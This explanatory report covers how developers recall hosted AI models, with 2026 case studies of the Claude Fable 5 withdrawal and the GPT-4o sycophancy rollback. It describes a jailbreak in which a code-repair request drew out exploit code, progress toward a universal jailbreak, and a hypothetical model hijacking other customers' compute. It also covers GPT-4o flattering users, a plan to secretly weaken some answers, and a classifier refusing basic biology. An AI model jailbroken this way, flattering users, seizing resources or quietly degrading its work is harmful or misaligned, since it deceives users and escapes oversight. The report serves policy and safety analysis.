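# Hosted-only access to AI models and the developer's power to recall them

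## Weights, hosted access and what recalling a model means

With hosted-only access, a developer keeps an artificial intelligence model on servers it controls. Customers send requests over a network and receive answers, but not the model itself. OpenAI supplies GPT-4 this way, and Anthropic did the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Other developers have published models for anyone to download, including Meta with Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek with DeepSeek v3.

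A developer that hosts its model can later switch it off, shut out certain customers, or replace it with a changed version. These steps are collectively called *recall*, and the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a recent case. A developer that has published its model can do none of this to the copies people have already downloaded.

### What the customer gets and what stays on the server

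A language model is a fixed pattern of arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights, using a vast body of text, until the model predicts text well. Running the finished model on new input is called inference. Besides the weights, inference needs only a fairly short program and enough computing power, so anyone with a copy of the weights and the machines can run the model, even without the developer's permission.

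The computing power needed to run a copy of a model varies a lot. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates the hardware needed for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights. At one byte per weight, the model fills 405 gigabytes of chip memory and needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 processors, which cost about $200,000 for the chips alone at early 2025 prices. At the original two bytes per weight, it fills 810 gigabytes and needs eleven processors, which cost about $300,000. Those prices exclude hobbyists but not mid-sized companies, and renting machines from a cloud provider is often easier than buying them. Small models need far less computing power, and an eight-billion-weight version of DeepSeek's R1 runs on a personal computer. Hardware costs therefore limit who can use a copy, but they give the developer no control over people who can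 afford the hardware.

Hosted customers use the model through a chat page or an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which their own software sends requests to the developer's server and gets results back. OpenAI (2020) described its first API as a "text in, text out" interface. Every request passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can check who is asking, keep a log, filter the answer or refuse the request. Solaiman and colleagues list the host's ability to block a user at any time as a benefit of APIs. They list as a risk that a model behind an API can change without notice, whereas a model on the customer's own hardware stays the same version for as long as the customer likes. The developer can make such changes, and can recall the model, because it controls the machines the model runs on.

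*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains hosting by noting that software is both information and a tool. People who have a model's weights can inspect, copy and share the file, and can run the model on a suitable computer. Hosting lets a developer offer use of the model without handing over the weights.

Several arrangements lie between a chat page and a public download. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, call each of them an access style. Their examples range from chat, through fine-tuning (further training on chosen data, which a developer can offer over an API without handing over the weights), to inspecting and modifying the weights directly. One model can have several styles at once: a chat page for the public, fine-tuning for trusted researchers, and the weights themselves for a government safety institute. A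 model can therefore look hosted-only to its ordinary customers while a cloud company that resells it, or a customer with its own machine room, holds copies of the weights. The developer's power to recall a model depends on *custody*, meaning physical and administrative control over every usable copy of the weights.

### Why nobody can call back a published copy

A copy of a weights file works as well as the original. It runs without contacting the developer or the server it came from, so the developer can't shut it off. The developer can stop new downloads from a site by taking the file down there. Solaiman and colleagues think such removals can limit malicious use, but people who already have the file keep it and can run it where nobody monitors them. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it, and people who want the fault will keep the old version.

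Giving the weights to a chosen few is not much safer because, as Shevlane points out, nobody can guarantee that the recipients will not share them. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model first, planning to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

Publishing only part of a system does not help either. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT often produced offensive text, so they published the model without the code that gets text out of it. The model was useless without that code, but users could get full use of it by finding a substitute online. Shevlane concludes from this that no amount of know-how permits only good uses, because the same know-how serves good and bad ends.

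Expiring licence keys, already used in ordinary software, are a partial remedy. Shevlane grants that such a key could in theory let a developer revoke a copy of a model on someone else's machine, but he thinks it would probably be less secure than hosting. The developer also could not directly see what the copy was doing in the meantime.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

Withholding weights for safety became a public controversy in February 2019. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the full version of GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that could write coherent paragraphs, because it feared the model would be used for fake news, impersonation and automated spam. It released a much smaller version instead. Academic researchers in language processing reacted mostly negatively. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in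 AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) reported their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason for secrecy beyond publicity.

In May OpenAI developed the experiment into a method it called staged release, which meant publishing a family of models in order of size and studying the effects after each step. OpenAI's August review lists releases of 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August. OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. Its report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), found minimal evidence of misuse.

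If there had been serious misuse, OpenAI could only have cancelled the next release. It said in August that malicious use of the 774-million-weight model might change its plans for the largest one, but it had already released the 774-million-weight model and could not recall it. Withholding the largest model also did not give OpenAI sole possession of the technique, since by then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

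Instead of publishing the weights of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, OpenAI began selling access to the model through its API in June 2020. The first reason it gave was that sales would help pay for research, safety and policy work. The second was that the models were too large and expensive for most outsiders to run. The last reason, which concerns recall, was that nobody can foresee all the uses of a model, so OpenAI felt safer with an API than with a published model for which "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications." Hosted access has had both commercial and safety motives ever since.

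Shevlane generalized this practice into a doctrine he called *structured access*. The developer controls how users interact with the system through two layers of protection. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing the use controls or building their own version of the system without them. Shevlane gives GPT-3 as an early example. He does not count GPT-2, because OpenAI chose which of its files to disclose but kept no control over what people did with them.

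Shevlane makes the claim about recall most plainly in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, his summary of the chapter. New technologies often run into the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can no longer undo a technology's effects by the time they can see them. Shevlane argues that structured access works against this because a developer who learns that a model is doing serious harm can withdraw access or narrow its scope. That would matter a good deal to anyone who fears there may be only one chance to get advanced AI right.

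I think a developer can recall a hosted-only model without having to track down copies, but dependence can also make a technology hard to reverse. In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) cite two early systems that were pulled quickly, Microsoft's chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta's science model Galactica after three days. Neither had been around long enough for many other products to rely on it. O'Brien, Ee and Williams worry that companies will be less willing to pull a model once customers have built it into a wide range of applications. Switching off a hosted model that has served hospitals for two years is technically as easy as it was on the first day, but much harder in practice because the hospitals have come to depend on it.

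Structured access also leaves a great deal of power with the developer, which may have a commercial interest in how it uses that power. Shevlane accepts this and answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. He adds that publishing a model spreads less power than people suppose, because users become free to use the technology but gain no say in how others use it.

### Withdrawal, restriction, modification, deletion

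*Withdrawal* means stopping service to everyone. OpenAI withdrew its AI text classifier because of its low accuracy. *Restriction* means stopping service to some users or for some uses, while everyone else keeps using the same model. OpenAI did this when it blocked access from Italy.

In a *modification*, customers keep their access but the model's behaviour changes. Suppose a developer finds that its model will write out the genomes of dangerous viruses, and adds a filter to block that output. Most customers will never notice. Replacing the weights or changing the standing instructions that the developer attaches to every request would also count as modification. Some changes could be classed as either modification or restriction. O'Brien and colleagues class output filters as restrictions on capability, which is reasonable from the perspective of a user whose request is blocked.

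*Deletion* destroys the weights, as when a company wipes the last drive holding a model it stopped offering years earlier. Customers cannot tell withdrawal from deletion, since their requests fail in either case. The developer can reverse a withdrawal the next morning, but after a deletion it would have to train the model again. Deletion also does not affect copies held elsewhere. If a developer wiped its own copy while a thief kept another, the stolen copy would still be dangerous, and the developer would have lost its best means of studying the fault.

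### The same words in European law

The EU's AI Act gives "recall" and "withdrawal" its own meanings. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, "recall of an AI system" covers measures meant to return a system to its provider, or "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers (roughly, its professional users) already have. "Withdrawal of an AI system" covers measures meant to keep a system that is still in the supply chain off the market. The marked-up text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows that amendments in 2026 did not change either definition.

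The legal distinction between withdrawal and recall makes sense for physical products such as toasters, where withdrawal stops further sales and recall covers the units customers already have. With a hosted model, switching off the server ends both new supply and existing use. When a developer "withdraws" a hosted model in the everyday sense, the nearest legal term is therefore "recall".

Both definitions concern AI systems, whereas the Act treats a general-purpose model as a component that developers can build into many systems. Yet under *Article 93* the European Commission may request that the provider of such a model "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model." Article 3 defines "making available on the market" for both models and systems, but it doesn't define withdrawing or recalling a model, so a lawyer has to apply the two system definitions by analogy.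 This gap matters little if the model is hosted, but if the weights are public, it is less clear what would count as withdrawal or recall. A provider might take its files offline and describe that as a measure aiming to disable use, even though every downloaded copy still worked.

From 2 August 2026, the Commission may request that a model be withdrawn or recalled "where necessary and appropriate", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. The same article lets the Commission request lesser steps to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation under the European Commission's *Article 92* has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. A systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The clause on withdrawal and recall has no such condition, which is odd, since these are the more drastic measures. Before any request, the AI Office,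 the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may open a dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

### Reach and the three lags

How much a recall achieves depends on how many copies it reaches and how soon. *Reach* is the share of running copies that the developer can switch off without anyone else's cooperation. A model that runs only on machines under the developer's sole control has a reach of 100 percent. A published model's reach falls as people download it and run their own copies.

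As for time, *detection lag* runs from the start of a fault to its discovery, *decision lag* from discovery to the order to act, and *execution lag* from the order until the last copy is off. For any group of copies:

exposure time = detection lag + decision lag + execution lag

Suppose a developer has 1,000 running copies of a model. It can switch off the 900 on its own servers, but the other 100 run on customers' networks with no internet connection, where the customers' staff must switch them off by hand. An update introduces a fault that makes the model give dangerous medical advice. Nobody notices for two days, and the developer then takes six hours to decide to withdraw the model. The copies on its own servers are off an hour later, but the customers need 30 days to switch off theirs.

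| | 900 copies in reach | 100 copies out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Decision lag | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Execution lag | 1 hour | 720 hours |
| Exposure time per copy | 55 hours | 774 hours |
| Total (copies × hours) | 49,500 copy-hours | 77,400 copy-hours |

A reach of 90 percent sounds like nearly complete control, but the remaining tenth of the copies accounts for 61 percent of the total exposure. In general, if *r* is the reach, the average exposure per copy is

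$$\text{detection} + \text{decision} + r \cdot e_{\text{in}} + (1-r) \cdot e_{\text{out}}$$

where $e_{\text{in}}$ and $e_{\text{out}}$ are the execution lags inside and outside the developer's reach. Here that comes to 48 + 6 + 0.9 + 72, or 126.9 hours. If the outside customers never act at all, the last term has no upper limit.

The sum also shows which improvements would help most. Making the off switch on the developer's own servers instant would save 900 copy-hours, less than 1 percent of the total. Noticing the fault in one day instead of two would save 24,000, or 19 percent, and getting the outside customers to finish in 15 days would save 36,000, or 28 percent.

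Copy-hours are a crude measure, because some copies serve far more people than others and harm need not build up evenly. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 through a software fault. They also note that once a user has received a pathogen's design and circulated it widely, containment of that incident has failed. The example is also favorable to the developer in that it gives both groups the same detection lag, although the developer sees none of the traffic on the closed networks and could easily miss a fault that showed up only there.

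### A scheme for acting after release

*Deployment Corrections*, which O'Brien, Ee and Williams wrote at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, seems to be the first detailed public plan for what a developer should do when a released model turns out to be dangerous. They claimed only that there had been "very little public work" on the subject. They borrowed the framework from cybersecurity, where organisations have long kept written plans for responding to break-ins.

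O'Brien and colleagues sort the possible corrections into five groups: blocking or admitting particular users, capping how often people can use the model, limiting its capabilities or features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting it down. A developer can combine them, for instance by keeping a list of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, who retain access while everyone else loses it. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adopts the same measures and treats them as a spectrum that ends in shutdown.

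Most of the scheme deals with procedure, in four stages (preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery), and much of it serves to shorten the lags in responding. In a case invented by O'Brien and colleagues, a model begins at one in the morning to hijack other customers' requests to get more computing power for a task. An automatic rule cuts off all but a few essential customers once more than 3 percent of answers draw a complaint. By five, the security team has worked out what is happening. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader consults the written plan and orders a full shutdown without them. The automatic rule removes most of the decision lag from the first response, and authority granted in advance means that the second does not have to wait for office hours. O'Brien and colleagues compare such arrangements to the cord that any worker on Toyota's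 production line may pull to stop the line.

If the threshold for recalling a model is too low, the developer will withdraw a sound model, break its customers' products, and perhaps lose those customers to a less cautious competitor. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want customers in sensitive fields to have a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They also want contracts to allow for corrections, so that the developer does not put a dangerous model back online to keep a promise of uninterrupted service.

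All of this presupposes control over access, and the paper states that the restrictions are largely unenforceable for models with public weights. It also expresses concern about partner companies that have the weights, and recommends requiring them to comply when the developer orders a correction. In the terms of the worked example, such a clause can shorten the partner's execution lag, but it doesn't extend the developer's reach, because somebody at the partner still has to carry out the order.

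## How recalls of hosted models have worked in practice

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights, according to its *System Card* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor traffic and block requests on subjects such as hacking and biology. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards for Mythos 5 and offered it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending critical software. Customers had lost access to both models by the night of 12 June.

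### From launch to withdrawal in three days

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models, tested Fable 5 after the launch and found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. At least five other companies called senior officials between that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

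An unnamed source on Anthropic's side told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving details of the threat. If the source is right, the deadline passed at 2:30 pm with the models still running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the written order arrived at 5:21 pm. The execution lag is better measured from that order, because only one side has described the contents of the call.

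Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a blog post named after Anthropic's own, published the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting through the API about once a minute. The script got a reply just before 9:58 pm Eastern and an error at 9:59, with a suggestion to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. The log marks the end of the execution lag, which was therefore about 4 hours and 38 minutes.

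That figure covers one account on one route, though Axios also reports that access was lost at about 10 pm. It probably overstates the engineering time, because Anthropic's leaders argued with the administration after learning that the order was coming, and someone then had to read the letter and work out what it required. The takedown took nine hours, counted from the 1 pm call.

### Why American customers lost access too

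The government had told Anthropic to keep both models from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign-national employees. It had not ordered a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone because the order took effect at once and, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time."

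A developer can restrict access quickly using facts it already holds about its customers. Anthropic could suspend an account or a company, and it was already keeping foreign adversaries out, but it did not know its users' citizenship. Asking them would have covered only some users, since many requests come from other companies' software. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that sales platforms and coding tools may pass prompts to the model on behalf of foreign staff and contractors. The developer never deals with those people. If Anthropic had checked passports at sign-up, it could have kept individual American subscribers online, but it would still have had to trust each corporate customer to check its own people.

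On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Mythos 5 return for organisations on a list attached to his letter. The permission covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This restriction was easier to apply than the earlier one because Anthropic only had to check whether a customer was on the list, which a host can do well. The version with fewer safeguards came back before the heavily guarded one, at least partly because it had few customers and Anthropic knew who they were.

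### The dispute over the fault

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's version the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said a trusted partner had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or pull the model, and "reluctantly" issued the order after Amodei declined. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* quotes a senior White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us." Anthropic's two public posts on the episode do not address the claim that Amodei refused.

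An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not share details of those discussions. Nolan cites people familiar with Amazon who said Jassy had told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other developers. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, played down Amazon's part. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told a House committee, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had evaluated the risks itself, and when members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

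Anthropic thinks the fault was minor. It says the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In Amazon's tests, the model identified several vulnerabilities this way and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit. If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not deprive attackers of this particular help, because they could download Kimi instead.

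Anthropic ran those tests in its own defence, so outside opinion matters. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the versions of the safeguards from before and after the repair and consider them extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony, unless CAISI thought even very strong safeguards were too weak for this model.

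There is a case for that view. Anthropic's comparison covers only what Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to produce, whereas the administration feared what a better technique might produce. Fable 5 shares its weights with a model that Anthropic ranks above every other at finding and exploiting software flaws, so only the safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute had also made progress against the safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes Xander Davies, who leads attack testing there. He wrote on launch day that his team had got malicious answers to single questions within a few hours of access. After two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row. He called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole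 range of forbidden uses. According to Anthropic, nobody had found one by 30 June.

Anthropic could have switched the model off at any point that Friday but judged that it should not. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. The developer normally controls how long it takes to decide on a recall, but in this case the delay ended only when the government made the decision.

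### The repair and the return

To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also causes more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

The false alarms follow from how Anthropic sets its classifiers. They block clearly harmful requests and also a safety margin of similar requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that only just works gets the user something harmless. Anthropic had already made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it judged that Amazon's technique got into the margin but did not reach the clearly harmful requests. To block the technique, the new classifier has to catch requests that resemble it. The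 technique was itself a request to find and fix bugs, so the classifier also catches some of the similar requests that programmers routinely send.

Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June in a letter telling Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model. The standoff had lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July and to its partners' clouds later. Within days, users complained that it now refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Anthropic responded that it would spend the coming weeks improving the classifier's accuracy.

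Anthropic took less than five hours to switch the model off, but more than two weeks to get permission to switch it back on. It could not restore the model without the consent of a regulator, which had published no standard for a sufficient repair.

Anthropic is now drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might well score high on the other two, because the request was so simple. The bar for the most severe class is high. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. For that class, Anthropic promises to begin "preliminary mitigations"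 as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but the promise does not mention withdrawing the model.

### An order under export law

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export controls in this way to AI models and to providing access to them. No interagency review took place. Kessler told Congress that such a letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

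The legal footing is uncertain because customers of a hosted model never see its weights or code. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* asks whether a Fable 5 customer receives either. The export bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it.

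Commerce could reply that access amounts to release because a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by training on enough of its answers. The essay calls this reply weak because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country do not cover finished programs, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work back from one to something like its source code. On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order.

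The order worked, whatever its legal merits, because Anthropic ran the service and complied. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, copies made over the next three days would have stayed in use. When a developer keeps custody of its model, any government with authority over the developer therefore has a practical way to recall the model.

American officials seem to have noticed the power this gives them. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not voluntarily show new models to the government before release. European politicians also noticed this power, and some called for home-grown models that Washington could not switch off.

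In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. But it objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow jailbreak, and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

### Rolling back a flattering GPT-4o

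In April 2025, OpenAI recalled an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, without any government involvement. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

The problem came from training. After a model has learned from text, OpenAI trains it further by scoring its answers and adjusting its weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to reward agreement, and OpenAI concluded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new score had probably weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. Several other changes, each of which looked good alone, may have added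 to the effect.

OpenAI began sending out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that go with every conversation), and this quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version first, and The Decoder (2025) reports that paying users were due to follow later on 29 April.

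| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) | GPT-4o update (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Fault begins | 9 June | 24 April |
| Discovery | by 11 June, at Amazon | 27 April, at OpenAI |
| Order to act | 12 June, by the US government | 27–28 April, by OpenAI |
| Correction | Withdrawal | New instructions, then old weights |
| Execution lag | 4 hours 38 minutes | Hours for the instructions, about 24 hours for the weights |

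The rollback took longer than the withdrawal of Fable 5, even though OpenAI had made the decision itself and had a sound older version ready. OpenAI had to keep the service running while it swapped the model, and it says it took the time to keep the system stable and avoid causing new faults. Two cases at two companies can't establish a general rule, but the difference makes sense because less can go wrong when a developer only has to stop serving a model. In both cases, most of the exposure came before anyone ordered the withdrawal or rollback.

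OpenAI could have avoided the exposure. Before the launch, some of its expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI launched it. The company later called this the wrong decision. Counting from the testers' remarks, the whole delay was decision lag. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would hold back a launch over behaviour problems even when its metrics look good.

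### Limits that users could not see

Unlike GPT-4o's flattery, which was obvious to anyone who used it, Fable 5 launched with a behaviour change that Anthropic had designed to go unnoticed. Willison (2026) preserved the original wording from the system card in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. According to the card, Anthropic would make the model less effective, without telling the user, for requests about developing leading language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips.

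Anthropic listed three possible methods. It could alter the user's prompt before the model read it. It could add a "steering vector", a set of numbers that pushes the model's behaviour in a chosen direction, to the model's internal calculations. It could also use a small amount of extra training that adjusts only a few weights. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. It said it wanted to avoid speeding up rival developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards.

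Researchers objected within hours of the launch. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) explained that a user could ask for help and receive a deliberately weakened answer with no sign that anything was missing. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said it was "appalling" to lose access to a research tool in such an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the covert limits strengthened the argument that talk of safety had been a cover for monopoly.

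By 11 June Anthropic had apologised, announced a reversal and rewritten the passage in the system card. Flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8, and software using the API would receive a reason for the refusal. The limits on the subject stayed in place. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build well because users can probe it for weaknesses. It said a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false alarms. This is a real engineering advantage, and it would apply equally to a developer hiding a filter against weapons research. But customers who can't tell a weakened answer from an ordinary failure have no way to report mistakes, and may build on bad advice.

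Outsiders could time the withdrawal of Fable 5 to the minute because their requests began to fail. But Willison's script would not have detected that a model had become worse at designing chips as long as the model still answered every greeting. Researchers learned of the hidden limits from a paragraph that Anthropic included in a 319-page document.

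## Who can switch off a model sold through a cloud partner

Anthropic could not fully withdraw Fable 5 by itself. On the evening of 12 June, Amazon told its cloud customers that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" to the model everywhere, according to a notice preserved by the outage tracker Pingoru (2026). Anthropic had to ask because Amazon ran its copies of the model in accounts that Anthropic's staff could not enter.

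A model sold through Amazon is still hosted-only, but the host may be a *cloud partner*, a cloud company that sells access to another developer's model on its own platform. Some partners hold a working copy of the weights, while others only check logins and bill customers.

### How Amazon Bedrock holds a model

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells models from many developers through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, it keeps one "Model Deployment Account" per developer in each Region (a geographic group of data centres). The Bedrock team owns and runs these accounts. After the developer delivers its model to AWS, AWS makes a full copy of the developer's "inference and training software" in the accounts. The developer cannot access the accounts, so it cannot see Bedrock's logs, customers' prompts or the model's responses.

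AWS's phrase does not mention weights, but a model can't answer anything without them. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that AWS deploys the models within its own cloud and that requests to them stay on its network, so the weights must be there too.

A developer cannot switch off a model on Amazon Bedrock by itself, however quickly AWS usually responds to requests. To withdraw the model, the developer has to send AWS a request, and AWS has to accept it and cut off access in every Region where it offers the model. If Anthropic closed its own API, cancelled every key it had issued and wiped its own servers, Bedrock customers could still use its models as before.

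Modifying a model has the same problem, since the new weights would have to be delivered and copied again. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* notes that even new features reach Bedrock on Amazon's release schedule, while a service that Anthropic runs itself typically gets them the same day.

### Reselling without a copy

That other service, Claude Platform on AWS, has a confusingly similar name but works differently. Customers log in with their AWS accounts and pay through AWS, but Anthropic runs the model on machines it manages. Requests may leave AWS for Anthropic's main cloud. In advice to start-ups, AWS describes who operates the model as the "most fundamental architectural distinction" between the ways of buying Claude. Anthropic can stop this service without AWS's help, and AWS could also shut customers out by refusing their logins.

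Anthropic operates both versions of Claude on Microsoft's Foundry platform, according to its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. One runs on Anthropic's infrastructure and includes every Claude model in Foundry, including Fable and Mythos. The other runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud and includes only some of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. On Azure, Anthropic has administrative control of the service, while Microsoft has physical control of the machines. Anthropic can stop serving the model there, but it depends on Microsoft to prevent anyone from copying the weights off the hardware.

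By contrast, Microsoft provides and manages both the hosting and the API for some other models in its catalogue, which it sells as "serverless" deployments. A customer therefore cannot tell from the name of the cloud platform who can switch a model off.

Google probably runs its copies of Claude itself, but the evidence is weaker than for Bedrock. It comes from a customer's question on a Microsoft forum in April 2026, *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure*. Sondre (2026) wrote there that Claude ran on the cloud company's own infrastructure in Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, unlike in Foundry. That is one user's account, and the location of the machines does not prove who operates the service, as the Azure version of Claude shows.

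| Service | Who runs the model | Whose machines | Can Anthropic stop it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Managed by Anthropic | Yes |
| Claude in Bedrock | AWS | AWS | No |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's infrastructure | Yes |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Microsoft | Yes |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Probably Google | Google | Probably not |

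A customer can buy from several of these services at once. Anthropic says Claude Platform on AWS has separate computing capacity from Bedrock and from Anthropic's own API, so customers can switch between them when one fails. This sensibly protects against outages, but it could undermine a recall. If Anthropic stopped the services it runs and AWS took another day to withdraw the model from Bedrock, customers' software might automatically switch to Bedrock and keep using the faulty model. The copies outside Anthropic's control would then handle more requests than before the recall.

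### What the developer can still see

Detecting misuse also depends on who runs the service. When AWS launched Fable 5 on Bedrock in June, customers had to turn on the "provider_data_share" setting, which let AWS retain their prompts and the model's answers and share them with Anthropic. Anthropic required the data to be kept for 30 days. This let Anthropic look for misuse on Bedrock even though it couldn't enter the accounts where the model ran.

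By September AWS had changed this. When it launched the successor model, Fable 5.1, AWS described the sharing mode as "legacy" and introduced "aws_review", in which Amazon's own staff carry out any human review and the data stays inside AWS. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets out rules that differ by model:

- For Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days and scans it automatically after the fact. Its staff may read whatever a classifier flags.
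- For OpenAI's hosted models, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask it to keep nothing.
- AWS exempts four of OpenAI's models, including the open-weight gpt-oss pair, from these retention rules.

AWS does not share any of the retained data with the developers. Until the end of 2026, it retains no Fable traffic from customers in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a programme it built with Anthropic. After that, AWS will keep their traffic for 30 days, as it does for other customers, though it plans to let them hold the data in their own storage under their own encryption keys.

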